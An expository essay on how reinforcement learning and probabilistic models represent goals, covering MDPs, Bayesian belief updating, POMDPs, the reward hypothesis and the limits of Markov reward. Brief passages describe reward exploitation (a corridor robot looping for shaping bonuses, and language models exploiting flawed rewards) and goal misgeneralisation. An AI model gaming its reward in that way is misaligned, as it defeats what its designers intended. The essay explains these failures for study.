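# Reinforcement learning and probabilistic models as representations of goals, intention and prediction in machines

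## Basic terms of agents, environments and probability

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the system receives after each action. A probabilistic model is a mathematical description of a process that gives a probability to each way the process might go. Engineers often combine the two, because a machine pursuing a goal in an uncertain world has to prefer some outcomes to others and predict which outcomes its actions will bring about.

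In an early mechanical account of prediction, *The Nature of Explanation*, the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) proposed that an organism carries in its head a "small-scale model" of the outside world and of its own possible actions, and tries out alternatives on the model before acting. By a model he meant any physical system with the same structure of relations as the process it imitates. Kelvin's tide predictor, an assembly of pulleys on levers, looks nothing like a tide, but it adds up oscillations of several frequencies so that the result rises and falls as the water does. Craik offered his account as a hypothesis and admitted that the physiological evidence was scanty. In 1957 Richard Bellman published a paper on the mathematics of Markovian decision processes, problems in which a decision-maker acts step by step and chance affects each result. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton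 and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, builds on that mathematics to develop a theory of agents that learn from experience. In the 1980s, Judea Pearl made it practical for machines to reason about many uncertain quantities at once by using Bayesian networks, diagrams whose arrows show which quantities depend directly on which others.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubted that an intelligent machine needs anything like Craik's model. The usual design divided a robot into units that processed information and passed representations to one another. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) described robots with no central system, made of separate activities that ran in parallel, each with its own connection to the world through perception and action. These robots moved around ordinary offices without supervision. Brooks later complained that critics often accused him of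 rejecting every kind of representation. In the passages from Brooks in a historical review, also titled *Intelligence without Representation*, he disputes a narrower assumption, that a machine must hold an objective model of the world with an up-to-date entry for each object. His robots show that some purposeful-looking behaviour needs no such model. How far this extends is less clear, particularly when the thing sought is out of sight or the effect of an action comes many steps later.

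### The loop and the Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning divides the world into an agent, which chooses actions, and an environment, which is everything that responds to them. At each time step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action. One step later it receives a reward and a new observation, and chooses again. The agent's policy is the rule that maps what it has observed to its next action. A policy can be a small table or a large neural network. It can also be random, giving each action a probability.

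The boundary between agent and environment marks the limit of the agent's control, which can differ from the physical edge of a robot's body. In the textbook's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a robot's motors and sensors count as part of the environment because the agent cannot change them at will. The computation of the reward also belongs to the environment, even when it happens inside the machine, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to alter it arbitrarily. The agent may know a great deal about its environment and still find the task difficult, just as a person can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still fail to solve it.

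The standard mathematical form of the loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and the rewards. One function can hold both the probabilities and the rewards:

p(s′, r | s, a)

The function p(s′, r | s, a) gives the probability that, after action a in state s, the next state is s′ and the reward is r. For any s and a, these probabilities sum to 1 over all next states and rewards. Summing over rewards alone gives the transition probability, p(s′ | s, a). The expected reward for taking action a in state s is the sum of all possible rewards, each weighted by its probability.

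One of the chapter's examples, a robot that collects empty drink cans, illustrates this. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, go back and recharge. Each can earns a reward of +1. A search that begins on a high battery leaves it high with probability α and low with probability 1 − α. A search that begins on a low battery leaves it low with probability β; with probability 1 − β the battery dies, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3. Searching finds more cans on average than waiting does, but it can drain the battery. The agent aims for a large sum of rewards over time. The value of a state under a given policy is the expected sum of rewards from that state, which Bellman's equations compute from the values of the states that can follow.

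A state is "Markov" if, given that state and the current action, the next state and reward don't depend on anything earlier. The chapter treats this as a requirement for whoever defines the states, who must include in each state everything about the past that affects the future. If the can-collecting robot's battery drained faster after three searches in a row, the states "high" and "low" would no longer be enough, and the state would also need a count of recent searches.

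### Bayes' rule and models of a process

The vertical bar in p(s′, r | s, a) denotes conditional probability. P(A | B) is the probability of A given that B is true, and it equals the probability that both are true divided by the probability of B.

Often the known conditional probability points the wrong way. Suppose the can-collecting robot has a warning light that comes on 90% of the time when the battery is low, but also 20% of the time when the battery is high, and suppose the battery is low on one occasion in ten. The light is on. How likely is it that the battery is low? Out of 1,000 occasions the battery is low on 100, and the light is on for 90 of these. The battery is high on the other 900, and the light is on for 180 of those. So the light is on 270 times in all, and on only 90 of them, a third, is the battery actually low. Bayes' rule puts the same calculation in general form:

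P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

Here h is a hypothesis and e is the evidence. The prior, P(h), is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence arrives, and the posterior, P(h | e), is its probability afterwards. In the example, the light raises the probability of a low battery from 10% to 33%. An agent that applies the rule to each new observation keeps a probability distribution over the possible states of the world, called its belief state.

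A probabilistic model of a process extends this from single events to whole courses of events. An MDP and a policy together form one. Writing π(a | s) for the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, the probability of a particular history is a product of terms, one for each thing that happens:

p(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × p(s₁, r₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × p(s₂, r₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

We can use a probabilistic model of a process to simulate it by drawing random histories, compute how likely a later event is, or infer by Bayes' rule what probably caused an observed event. Kelvin's machine was also a model, but it gave a single forecast rather than a probability distribution over possible outcomes.

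The probabilities in an MDP describe the environment, and the agent need not know them. Some agents have or learn a world model, which predicts what the environment will do next given the situation and an action, and they can use it to plan. A model-free agent learns values or a policy directly from experience, without estimating the transition probabilities. Both kinds of agent can learn to do well in the same MDP, which is one reason good behaviour is weak evidence about what an agent contains.

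### The parcel robot

For example, a robot must find a parcel that is equally likely to be in room A or room B. It can open room A, open room B, or look. Opening either room ends the task. Looking gives a reward of −1 and a report of the parcel's location that is correct 80% of the time. The robot may look as often as it likes, each report is right or wrong independently of the others, and the total score is the plain sum of the rewards.

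| Action | If the parcel is in A | If the parcel is in B |
|---|---|---|
| Open A | +10, task ends | −10, task ends |
| Open B | −10, task ends | +10, task ends |
| Look | −1; report is "A" with probability 0.8, "B" with 0.2 | −1; report is "B" with probability 0.8, "A" with 0.2 |

The state is the parcel's location, and looking does not change it. Until the robot opens a door, it sees only reports about the state, not the state itself. This makes the task a partially observable MDP (POMDP), which is an MDP with an added set of observations and a probability for each observation in each state. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) applied techniques from operations research to such problems in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*.

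The parcel task closely resembles the tiger problem, a well-known teaching example that software documentation on R-universe credits to the same three researchers in 1994. *Partial Observability*, by Sutton and Barto, presents a version in which a tiger is behind one door and a big reward is behind the other. Listening carries a small penalty and indicates the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. After a door opens, the problem restarts with the tiger and reward in new random positions, whereas the parcel robot has a single attempt.

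### Three places for a goal

In a system like this robot, a goal such as finding the parcel can be located in three different places, and the three versions do not always match.

The first is the reward used for training. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes the reward function in an MDP as representing the agent's goal by assigning a number to each possible experience. For the parcel robot, these numbers are +10 and −10, with −1 for gathering information. The designer chooses them, and they are part of the environment rather than the agent. After training, the policy may run for years without receiving another reward.

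A goal can also be an input to the policy, which is then called goal-conditioned. The textbook chapter includes an example, though it doesn't discuss this point. An agent sets the temperature and stirring rate of a bioreactor, a vat in which bacteria produce useful chemicals, and one of its inputs is a symbol for the target chemical. If the symbol changes, the same agent should produce a different chemical without any internal change. A parcel robot could be goal-conditioned too, if it received the word "parcel" or "toolbox" at the start of each run. Training must teach the policy to use this input, since a policy that had learned to ignore the word would keep fetching parcels whatever the instruction.

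Finally, a goal can be implicit in the policy's learned parameters, the numbers that training adjusts to earn more reward, without anyone having written it there. Suppose that in every training run a lamp was on in the room with the parcel. A policy that always opened the lit room would score 10 every time without losing points for looking, so training would favour it over a policy that relied on the reports. If the lamp were then on in the other room, the robot would go straight to the wrong door, even though the training reward was correct. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation when the robot competently pursues something other than what the reward was meant to teach. But the robot's behaviour here fits equally well with another reading, in which it still seeks the parcel but has a false belief about lamps.

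### Having a goal and fitting the description

Both readings assume that the robot has goals and beliefs. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) gave an influential account of what that assumption amounts to. He distinguished three strategies for predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, one uses its material make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as designed, so anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on them. For Dennett, any system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and extensively from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense.

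Dennett's intentional stance seems far too generous in what it counts as an agent, because, as he concedes, a lectern behaves exactly like a rational agent that wants above all to stay where it is. He answers that taking the stance toward a lectern gains us nothing, because we already knew it would stay put and chose its "desires" to fit. A thermostat is harder to dismiss. We can credit it with a belief that the room is too cold, but if the same mechanism is connected to a water tank, the "belief" is about water. As the thermostat is given eyes, a knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, its internal states could do fewer and fewer other jobs. Dennett sees no point in this progression at which real representation suddenly begins.

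Dennett's earlier paper *Intentional Systems* (1971) raises the fair worry that all this depends only on the observer, because it counts a thing as an intentional system only relative to someone who is trying to explain and predict it. By 1981 he held that we are free to choose a stance, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact. He imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone. They would miss a real pattern if they did not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order for 500 shares.

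In the same essay, Dennett distinguishes two claims, and this distinction matters most for the study of machines. The first claim is that the intentional stance reveals a real pattern in behaviour. The second is that a matching pattern inside the system produces that behaviour. Evidence for the first does not establish the second. Dennett thought some version of the second would probably prove true of people, because a finite brain copes with endlessly many new situations and language was the only known code with that capacity. He did not think the argument overwhelming. A system that shows only the outer pattern can be described as having a goal. A system that internally represents a goal also contains some state that stands for the outcome sought and steers behaviour towards it.

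Abel and Ho use the more demanding notion, in which goals are representations that combine with knowledge about the world to guide behaviour. This distinguishes goals from habits. In the classic test, experimenters train a rat to run to water in a maze and then change the outcome by moving the water. If the rat stops running to the old place with minimal further training, psychologists take this as evidence of a goal. The further training must be minimal because an animal with long practice at such changes might have learned the switch as another habit.

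The same test would distinguish two parcel robots that behave identically in the original task. One follows a fixed table that lists an action for each sequence of reports. The other stores a description of the parcel and works out at each step which action is most likely to reach it. The intentional stance applies equally well to both. But if the parcel becomes worthless and a toolbox in the other room becomes valuable, the first robot needs a new table, while the second needs only a description of the toolbox.

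## How reward and value express a goal

A reward function attaches a number to each step, whereas a goal usually concerns a whole course of events. The return connects the two. It is the sum of all the rewards from some moment onwards. In a task without an end this sum could grow without limit, so most methods shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

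With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 if it comes at the next step, 0.9 one step later and 0.81 the step after that. A discount factor close to 0 favours policies that do well over the next few steps, and one close to 1 favours policies that give up small rewards now for larger ones later.

The value of a state is then the expected discounted return from it. Once the first reward has arrived, what remains is the return from the next state, discounted once. That observation gives the Bellman equation:

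V(s) = Σ π(a | s) Σ p(s′, r | s, a) × [r + γV(s′)]

The inner sum averages over the possible outcomes of action a, and the outer sum averages over the actions the policy may pick. Each state has one such equation, and together the equations determine all the values. For the best possible policy, a maximum over actions replaces the outer average.

For example, a robot walking along a corridor might receive a reward of 1 on reaching the end and 0 at every other step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value is 1 one step from the end, 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 two steps away, and 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 three steps away. The robot is rewarded only at the end, but the values increase towards it from everywhere in the corridor, so a robot that knows them can get there by always stepping to the neighbouring spot with the higher value.

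### Learning from experience

An agent that does not know the transition probabilities can estimate values as it goes. In temporal-difference learning, it corrects its estimate after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α × [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The term in brackets is the difference between two estimates of the same quantity. The old estimate is V(s), and the new one is slightly better informed because it includes the reward received. The step size α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one. With α = 0.5 and all values starting at 0, the corridor's values change as follows.

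| | Three steps away | Two steps away | One step away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the first pass | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After the second pass | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| After the third pass | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| True value | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

On the first pass, the robot learns nothing until its last step, when the estimate moves halfway from 0 to 1. On the second pass, the second-to-last step leads to a spot with an estimated value of 0.5, so the estimate for that step moves halfway towards 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Each pass extends the reward's effect one step further back. Q-learning, a widely used variant, stores a value for each pair of state and action, so the agent can choose between actions without knowing where they lead.

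Policy-gradient methods directly adjust the policy's parameters θ, which set the probability of each action, so that actions followed by high returns become more probable. If each action contributes its return times ∇ log π(a | s) to the adjustment, then on average θ moves along the gradient of the expected return, the direction in which that return rises fastest. Suppose a robot at a junction turns right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and only a right turn earns a reward, which is 1. If θ starts at 0, left and right are equally likely, and the derivative of the log-probability of turning right is 0.5. With a step size of 1, one right turn raises θ to 0.5 and the probability of turning right to 0.62. After a left turn, the return is 0 and θ does not change. Because returns are noisy, practical versions usually subtract a baseline, often an estimate of V(s), and reinforce only actions that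 turned out better than expected.

If the reward moves to the other end of the corridor, both kinds of agent have to learn again, like the parcel robot with the fixed table.

### The reward hypothesis

The best-known account of which goals a reward can express is the reward hypothesis. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* dates it to 2004, when Richard Sutton proposed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number the agent receives. If the hypothesis is true, and if intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, as the computer scientist John McCarthy held, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence.

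In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Bowling, Martin and colleagues try to establish exactly what the hypothesis assumes. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. When chance is involved, the preferences are between probability distributions over histories. A reward is Markov if it depends only on the latest step. They prove that a Markov reward with a suitable discount captures a preference if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms. Four of the axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice.

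Completeness requires an agent, given any two gambles, to prefer one or be indifferent between them, as someone might be between an apple and a banana. Someone who considers justice and mercy incomparable breaks this axiom, because they neither prefer one nor are indifferent. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that living things break it too, because no single scale ranks organisms in different ecological niches, such as grass and grasshoppers. That seems right about evolution as a whole, but an individual grasshopper's preferences might still be complete.

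Transitivity rules out cyclic preferences. A traveller who prefers the train to the bus, the bus to the plane and the plane to the train has no consistent goal that a reward could represent.

Independence means that mixing the same third option into two gambles must not change which is better. Goals with a budget can violate this condition. Suppose a courier firm wants to make as many deliveries as possible while damaging no more than one parcel a day on average. The slow route delivers four parcels a day and damages none, while the fast route delivers ten and damages two, so the firm must prefer the slow route. If each route is instead mixed with a half chance of staying at home, the slow mixture delivers two parcels on average. The fast mixture delivers five and damages one, which is within the budget, so the firm now prefers the fast mixture.

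Subtracting a penalty for each damaged parcel doesn't fix this. The fast route is always best if the penalty is less than three deliveries per damaged parcel, and the slow route is always best if it is more. At exactly three, the two routes and every mixture of them tie. But the firm's best plan is a specific mixture, choosing between the routes by coin toss each morning, which averages seven deliveries and one damaged parcel. Hamidi and Deacon see the same structure in an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk of death within limits. I find this case much stronger than the one about niches because it concerns what a single creature is trying to do.

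Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. A robot that puts avoiding injury to people absolutely ahead of delivering parcels violates this axiom. Let A be two safe deliveries, B one safe delivery and C an injury. A for certain is better than B, but a gamble with even the slightest chance of C is worse than B, so no gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

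A preference that meets these four axioms has a utility function, which gives each history a number and each gamble the average of its histories' numbers. A reward is then easy to define as the change in utility that each new step brings. But that change may depend on everything that happened before, so the reward need not be Markov. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, to close the gap. In terms of utility, for any step t and any two futures A and B, it comes to this:

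u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Putting the same step t before two futures, A and B, multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, so it may shrink the difference but can't reverse their order. When γ(t) is 1, the delay leaves the difference unchanged, and an even chance of "A after step t" or "B at once" is exactly as good as an even chance of "B after step t" or "A at once".

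The five axioms imply that u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), which has the same form as the Bellman equation. The discount γ(t) is thus part of the goal, and it can differ from step to step. If it is always 1, the agent maximises the sum of rewards, and a discount of 0 excludes all later rewards, as at the end of an episode. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had already derived a similar formula from the condition that a shared past does not affect how futures compare. Their multiplier can be larger than 1, so a step can also increase the weight of later rewards.

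Aversion to risk can break the fifth axiom. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses whether to add 0 or 1. Always adding 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Adding 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1 always gives a total of 1. If the goal is to maximize the average minus the variance multiplied by a number greater than 2, the second plan is better, but the agent must remember the first number to follow it.

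Psychologists have documented many ways in which people's choices violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Bowling and colleagues answer that how people behave in pursuit of a goal is distinct from the goal itself. This is a fair reply when the violations are mistakes, but it doesn't apply to the courier firm, whose goal itself violates an axiom.

### A goal that no Markov reward expresses

Two years earlier, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked a narrower question, whether a designer can always find a Markov reward that conveys a chosen task to a learning agent in a known environment with finitely many states. In the simplest version, the task is a set of acceptable policies, and the reward must give every acceptable policy a higher value than every other policy. They proved that for some environments and tasks no such reward exists. One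 example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. The only acceptable policies are always going north, always going south, always going east and always going west.

A case with two states is small enough to prove in full. An agent moves between states X and Y, and in each it can choose L or R. Its choices have no effect on where it goes next. The goal is to take the same action in both states, so the policies LL and RR are acceptable while LR and RL are not. Let x and y be the total discounted weights of the agent's visits to X and Y. These weights are the same for all four policies, because actions don't affect the transitions. Then:

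V(LL) = x·r(X, L) + y·r(Y, L)

V(RR) = x·r(X, R) + y·r(Y, R)

V(LR) = x·r(X, L) + y·r(Y, R)

V(RL) = x·r(X, R) + y·r(Y, L)

The first two lines contain the same four terms as the last two, so V(LL) + V(RR) = V(LR) + V(RL). If LL and RR each had a higher value than both LR and RL, the left side would be larger than the right, so no choice of rewards can express this goal. Rewarding L in both states makes LL the best policy but RR the worst, and any reward that raises the value of RR also raises the value of one of the unacceptable policies. The goal also violates temporal γ-indifference, because whether L or R is better in Y depends on the step taken in X.

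Some failures are less interesting, such as when Alice cares what Bob would do in a state he never reaches. Policies that differ only in that state earn the same reward, so no reward function can express her preference between them. Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases by defining goals in terms of what actually happens.

The problem also arises outside contrived examples. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, in small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also gave a reasonably fast algorithm that finds a reward when one exists and reports when none does, but it requires knowledge of the environment. A task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but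 no single reward that works in all of them.

### Memory, logic and programs

The usual reply to the two-state proof is to give the agent a memory. If the state in Y includes the action taken in X, a reward of 1 for a matching action expresses the goal perfectly. Memory also solves the risk example, but it multiplies the number of states. An agent that must remember ten earlier choices between L and R needs 1,024 versions of each state, and it has to learn a value for every one.

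A reward machine has a few states of its own, which store only what the task requires it to remember. These states change as events occur and determine which rewards apply. For "same action in both states", the machine needs three: nothing chosen yet, L chosen and R chosen. Linear temporal logic replaces rewards with formulas built from operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", and the agent maximises the probability that the formula is true of its whole history. For the same task, the formula is "always L, or always R". A formula is either true or false, so once three deliveries satisfy one, the agent gains nothing from a fourth.

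Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 of these languages in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. They found that reward machines, temporal logic and long-run average reward can each express a task that the other two cannot. Some very general languages, such as arbitrary functions from whole histories to numbers, can express everything the less general ones can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of these is practical to optimise in general. The comparison also matters for systems that learn their rewards from people, since many of them rely on the assumption that a Markov reward can express what people want.

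### Several rewards, and "Reward is enough"

Another reply is to keep a separate reward for each thing that matters and combine them only when judging the whole outcome. A weighted sum can miss good compromises. Suppose three plans score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on speed and safety. If the weights sum to 1, at least one of the extreme plans always scores 5 or more while the balanced plan scores 4, so a weighted sum never selects the balanced plan. Tossing a coin to choose between the extreme plans gives an average of 5 on both speed and safety, but each run still scores 0 on one of them. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the designer cares about the average or about each run.

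*Reward is enough* (2021), a much-discussed article by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". On this view, abilities such as perception, language and social intelligence can all arise in an agent that maximises a single reward. A squirrel's reward might be how long it survives, and a kitchen robot's might be how healthily its user eats. In a 2021 interview on AIhub, Sutton agreed that it was "not unfair" to read the position as a claim that an agent maximising reward in a general setting will become generally intelligent. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues responded to the article the same year in *Scalar reward is not enough*.

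The reward hypothesis is about which goals a reward can express, whereas "Reward is enough" is about what an agent will learn while maximising one. The two-state proof therefore doesn't refute "Reward is enough", because an agent might become very capable while maximising a reward that expresses only simple goals.

Vamplew and colleagues accept part of the claim, agreeing that a single reward is sufficient for knowledge, learning and imitation, and for basic language. Their strongest objection is that a single reward makes it hard to generalise to new tasks. An agent that has seen only one combined reward has no basis for adjusting if the balance between the reward's components changes, while an agent that has tracked the components separately can adapt almost at once. They also point out that evolution may select for reproduction alone, but the animals it produces have many separate drives,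 such as pain, which needs an immediate response, and hunger, which can wait for hours or days. Silver and colleagues had argued that a solution to the general problem also solves the special cases. Vamplew and colleagues reply that the single reward is itself the special case, because it is a list of rewards with only one entry.

Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, traced the thesis that reward is enough to radical behaviourism and to the economists' picture of people as maximisers of gain. A critic in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called the thesis so vague as to be almost meaningless, and said it rested on repeated assertion instead of specific evidence. The charge of vagueness has some force, because if an agent fails to develop an ability, a defender can always say that the environment was too simple or the training too short. It is hard to see what result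 would count against the thesis, though it might still be useful as a research strategy. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, list the reward hypothesis itself among the field's dogmas.

### Reward as syntax, preference as meaning

A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho explain why by borrowing a distinction from linguistics. "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" have different syntax, or form, but the same meaning. Likewise, rewards are the form in which someone writes a goal, and their meaning is the preference between policies that they produce. Doubling every reward leaves that preference unchanged, so both versions express the same goal. If rewards are treated as a language in this way, the expressivity theorem shows that the language cannot express certain preferences between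 policies.

The distinction also explains why combining goals differs from combining behaviours. Abel and Ho describe a rat that wants a big cheese and a small blue one in one situation, and the big cheese and a small pink one in another. The best path for each goal curves past the small cheese on the way to the big one. Averaging the two paths might send the rat straight to the big cheese, missing both small ones, but a rat with the combined goal should collect all three.

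For any fixed policy, the value under the sum of two rewards is the sum of its values under each reward. But the policy that maximises the summed reward may be quite different from the policies that maximise each reward alone, and from anything halfway between them. Averaging those policies can therefore give the wrong behaviour, so the agent has to combine the goals first and then work out how to act.

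Two ways of stating a goal can mean the same thing but differ in usefulness. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" call for much the same behaviour, but the second is easier to plan with, because thinking of one dish to cook is simpler than thinking of all the restaurants to avoid. Much of the popularity of Markov rewards comes from a similar advantage, since Bellman's equation works on them one step at a time. Programs that compute rewards can express more, including goals that depend on time and on how parts fit together. Abel and Ho list these programs among the alternatives, along with temporal logic.

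### Rewards that express the wrong goal

A designer can also write a reward that correctly expresses the wrong goal. An agent trained on it learns to maximise the reward as written, so any difference from what the designer meant will show up in its behaviour. The details are often the hard part to specify. Abel and colleagues give the example of deciding how much reward a household robot should lose for scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. If the reward doesn't account for the wall, the robot loses nothing by scuffing it.

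A classic example from the 1990s concerns small bonuses for progress. Designers often add them because a reward that comes only at the end of a long task is slow to learn from, as the corridor showed. Suppose the corridor robot receives an extra 0.5 for each step towards the end and nothing for a step back. One step from the end, it can finish and collect 1.5, or it can step back and forward for ever, collecting 0.5 on every second step. At a discount of 0.9, the second option is worth 0.45/(1 − 0.81), or about 2.37, so the best policy under this reward never reaches the end.

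In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which bonuses can be added to a reward without changing the best policy. Each state s has a number Φ(s), its potential, which is 0 at the end of the task, and the agent receives a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for each move from s to s′. When the discounted bonuses are added up, every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, which leaves only −Φ of the starting state. The agent's actions don't affect that amount, so the best policy stays the same. Abel and Ho illustrate the point with a marathon runner who rewards herself for beating yesterday's time. Unless she also penalises herself for getting slower, her best strategy is to slow down and improve again, over and over.

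With the potential method, the hints don't change which behavior is best under the original reward, but the method can't correct a reward that was wrong from the start. Designers still face this problem with far larger systems, including language models that learn to exploit flaws in their rewards.

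## How an agent tracks what it cannot see

A value function assigns a number to each state, so it is little help to an agent that cannot tell which state it is in. In a POMDP such as the parcel task, the agent's only evidence about the state comes from observations. The observation function O(o | s′, a) gives the probability of observing o after action a leads to state s′. POMDPs date from the 1960s, and *Point-based approximations for fast POMDP solving* describes them as possibly the most general representation of planning under uncertainty for a single agent.

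Let b(s) be the probability of state s in the agent's belief state. After an action a and an observation o, the agent updates its belief in two steps. It first predicts where the action has probably led:

b̄(s′) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

It then corrects the prediction by Bayes' rule, with b̄ as the prior:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × b̄(s′) / P(o | b, a)

The denominator is the sum of the numerators over all states, so the new probabilities sum to 1.

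Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a robot in a row of four squares. The third square is the goal, and the other three look alike. A move succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise goes the opposite way. A move into a wall leaves the robot in place. The robot is equally likely to start in any of the three non-goal squares. It then moves east and does not see the goal.

| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 (goal) | Square 4 |
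|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Prediction after moving east | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| Correction: no goal in sight | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| After a second move east, still no goal | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 |

If the robot does not see the goal after a move, it can rule out square 3, and the correction scales up the probabilities of the other squares. After two such moves the robot is probably in square 4 and should turn back west. A robot that reacted only to its latest observation could not work this out, because squares 1, 2 and 4 look the same.

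### Why the belief is enough

The belief state is all that an agent needs to keep from its history, provided that its model of the environment is correct. The expected reward for an action is an average over b(s). The probability of each next observation also depends only on b and the action, and the next belief follows from b, the action and the observation. So if two histories lead to the same belief, every plan has the same prospects after both. The beliefs are therefore the states of a new MDP, and Bellman's equation applies to them:

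V(b) = max over a of [Σ b(s) × r(s, a) + γ Σ P(o | b, a) × V(b′)]

Here r(s, a) is the expected reward for action a in state s. If the agent is unsure of the rules, it can treat them as part of the hidden state.

An agent needs to track more than the most probable state. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a lost robot may do best to ask for directions or read a map, and it can choose such actions sensibly only if it accounts for its own uncertainty.

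### The parcel robot's best policy

In the parcel task, the prediction step leaves the belief unchanged because the parcel doesn't move. The belief that the parcel is in room A starts at 0.5. A report of "A" raises it to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8, and a second report of "A" raises it to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 0.94. Each report of "A" multiplies the odds on room A by four, and each report of "B" divides them by four. Opposite reports cancel, so the belief depends only on the number of "A" reports minus the number of "B" reports.

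If the parcel is in the likelier room with probability p, opening that room earns 20p − 10 on average. This average is 0 with no lead, 6 with a lead of one, 8.82 with a lead of two and 9.69 with a lead of three. At a lead of three the robot should open the room, because another look would subtract 1 from a final reward of at most 10, leaving no more than 9. The two rooms are symmetrical, so only the size of the lead matters, and that leaves four policies to compare: opening a room immediately, or waiting for a lead of one, two or three.

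| Policy | Chance of the right room | Average number of looks | Average total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open at once | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Look until one room leads by one | 80% | 1 | 5 |
| Look until one room leads by two | 94.1% | 2.94 | 5.88 |
| Look until one room leads by three | 98.5% | 4.85 | 4.85 |

The best policy waits for a lead of two. To derive its value, let V₀ be the value with no lead and V₁ the value with a lead of one. The first look always produces a lead of one, so V₀ = −1 + V₁. The next report agrees with the first with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and otherwise the robot is back where it started:

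V₁ = −1 + 0.68 × 8.82 + 0.32 × V₀

Solving the two equations gives V₀ = 4/0.68, or about 5.88.

The second look is worth taking only because the robot can look again if the first two reports conflict. If it had to open a door right after the second look, taking that look would lower the expected reward from 6 to 5, so a robot limited to two looks should stop after one. The value of information depends on what the agent can do afterwards, including gathering more.

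The task doesn't reward the robot for knowing where the parcel is, and each look reduces its reward by 1. The robot looks because the reward for opening a door depends on the parcel's location, which it is unsure of. If each look reduced the reward by 2 instead, the best policy would be to look just once, and if the reduction were more than 6, the robot should guess without looking. A robot that started out 95% sure should also open the door without looking. An agent can therefore seek information without a separate drive for curiosity, although some objectives, such as expected free energy, include a term for information. An agent that learns by trial and error may still need an added incentive to explore, because it does not know at first that looking increases its total reward.

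Kaelbling and colleagues do not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information. Most actions do both. For example, a robot that stops to ask a question is also delayed, and one that drives into a dead end also learns where the wall is.

### Approximations and the cost of planning

A robot in a large building has too many possible positions for an exact table of probabilities. The Kalman filter represents the belief as a normal distribution, so it stores only a mean and a variance (or, in several dimensions, a covariance matrix). Suppose the prediction step puts a robot 10 metres along a corridor with a variance of 3, and a sensor with a variance of 1 puts it at 14 metres. The filter moves the estimate by 3/(3 + 1) of the difference, to 13 metres, and the variance falls to 0.75. The result is exact if the world changes linearly and all the noise is normally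 distributed. The filter fails when almost all the probability is divided between the north-east corners of the fourth and seventh floors, an example from Kaelbling and colleagues. The mean would be between the floors, where the robot almost certainly isn't.

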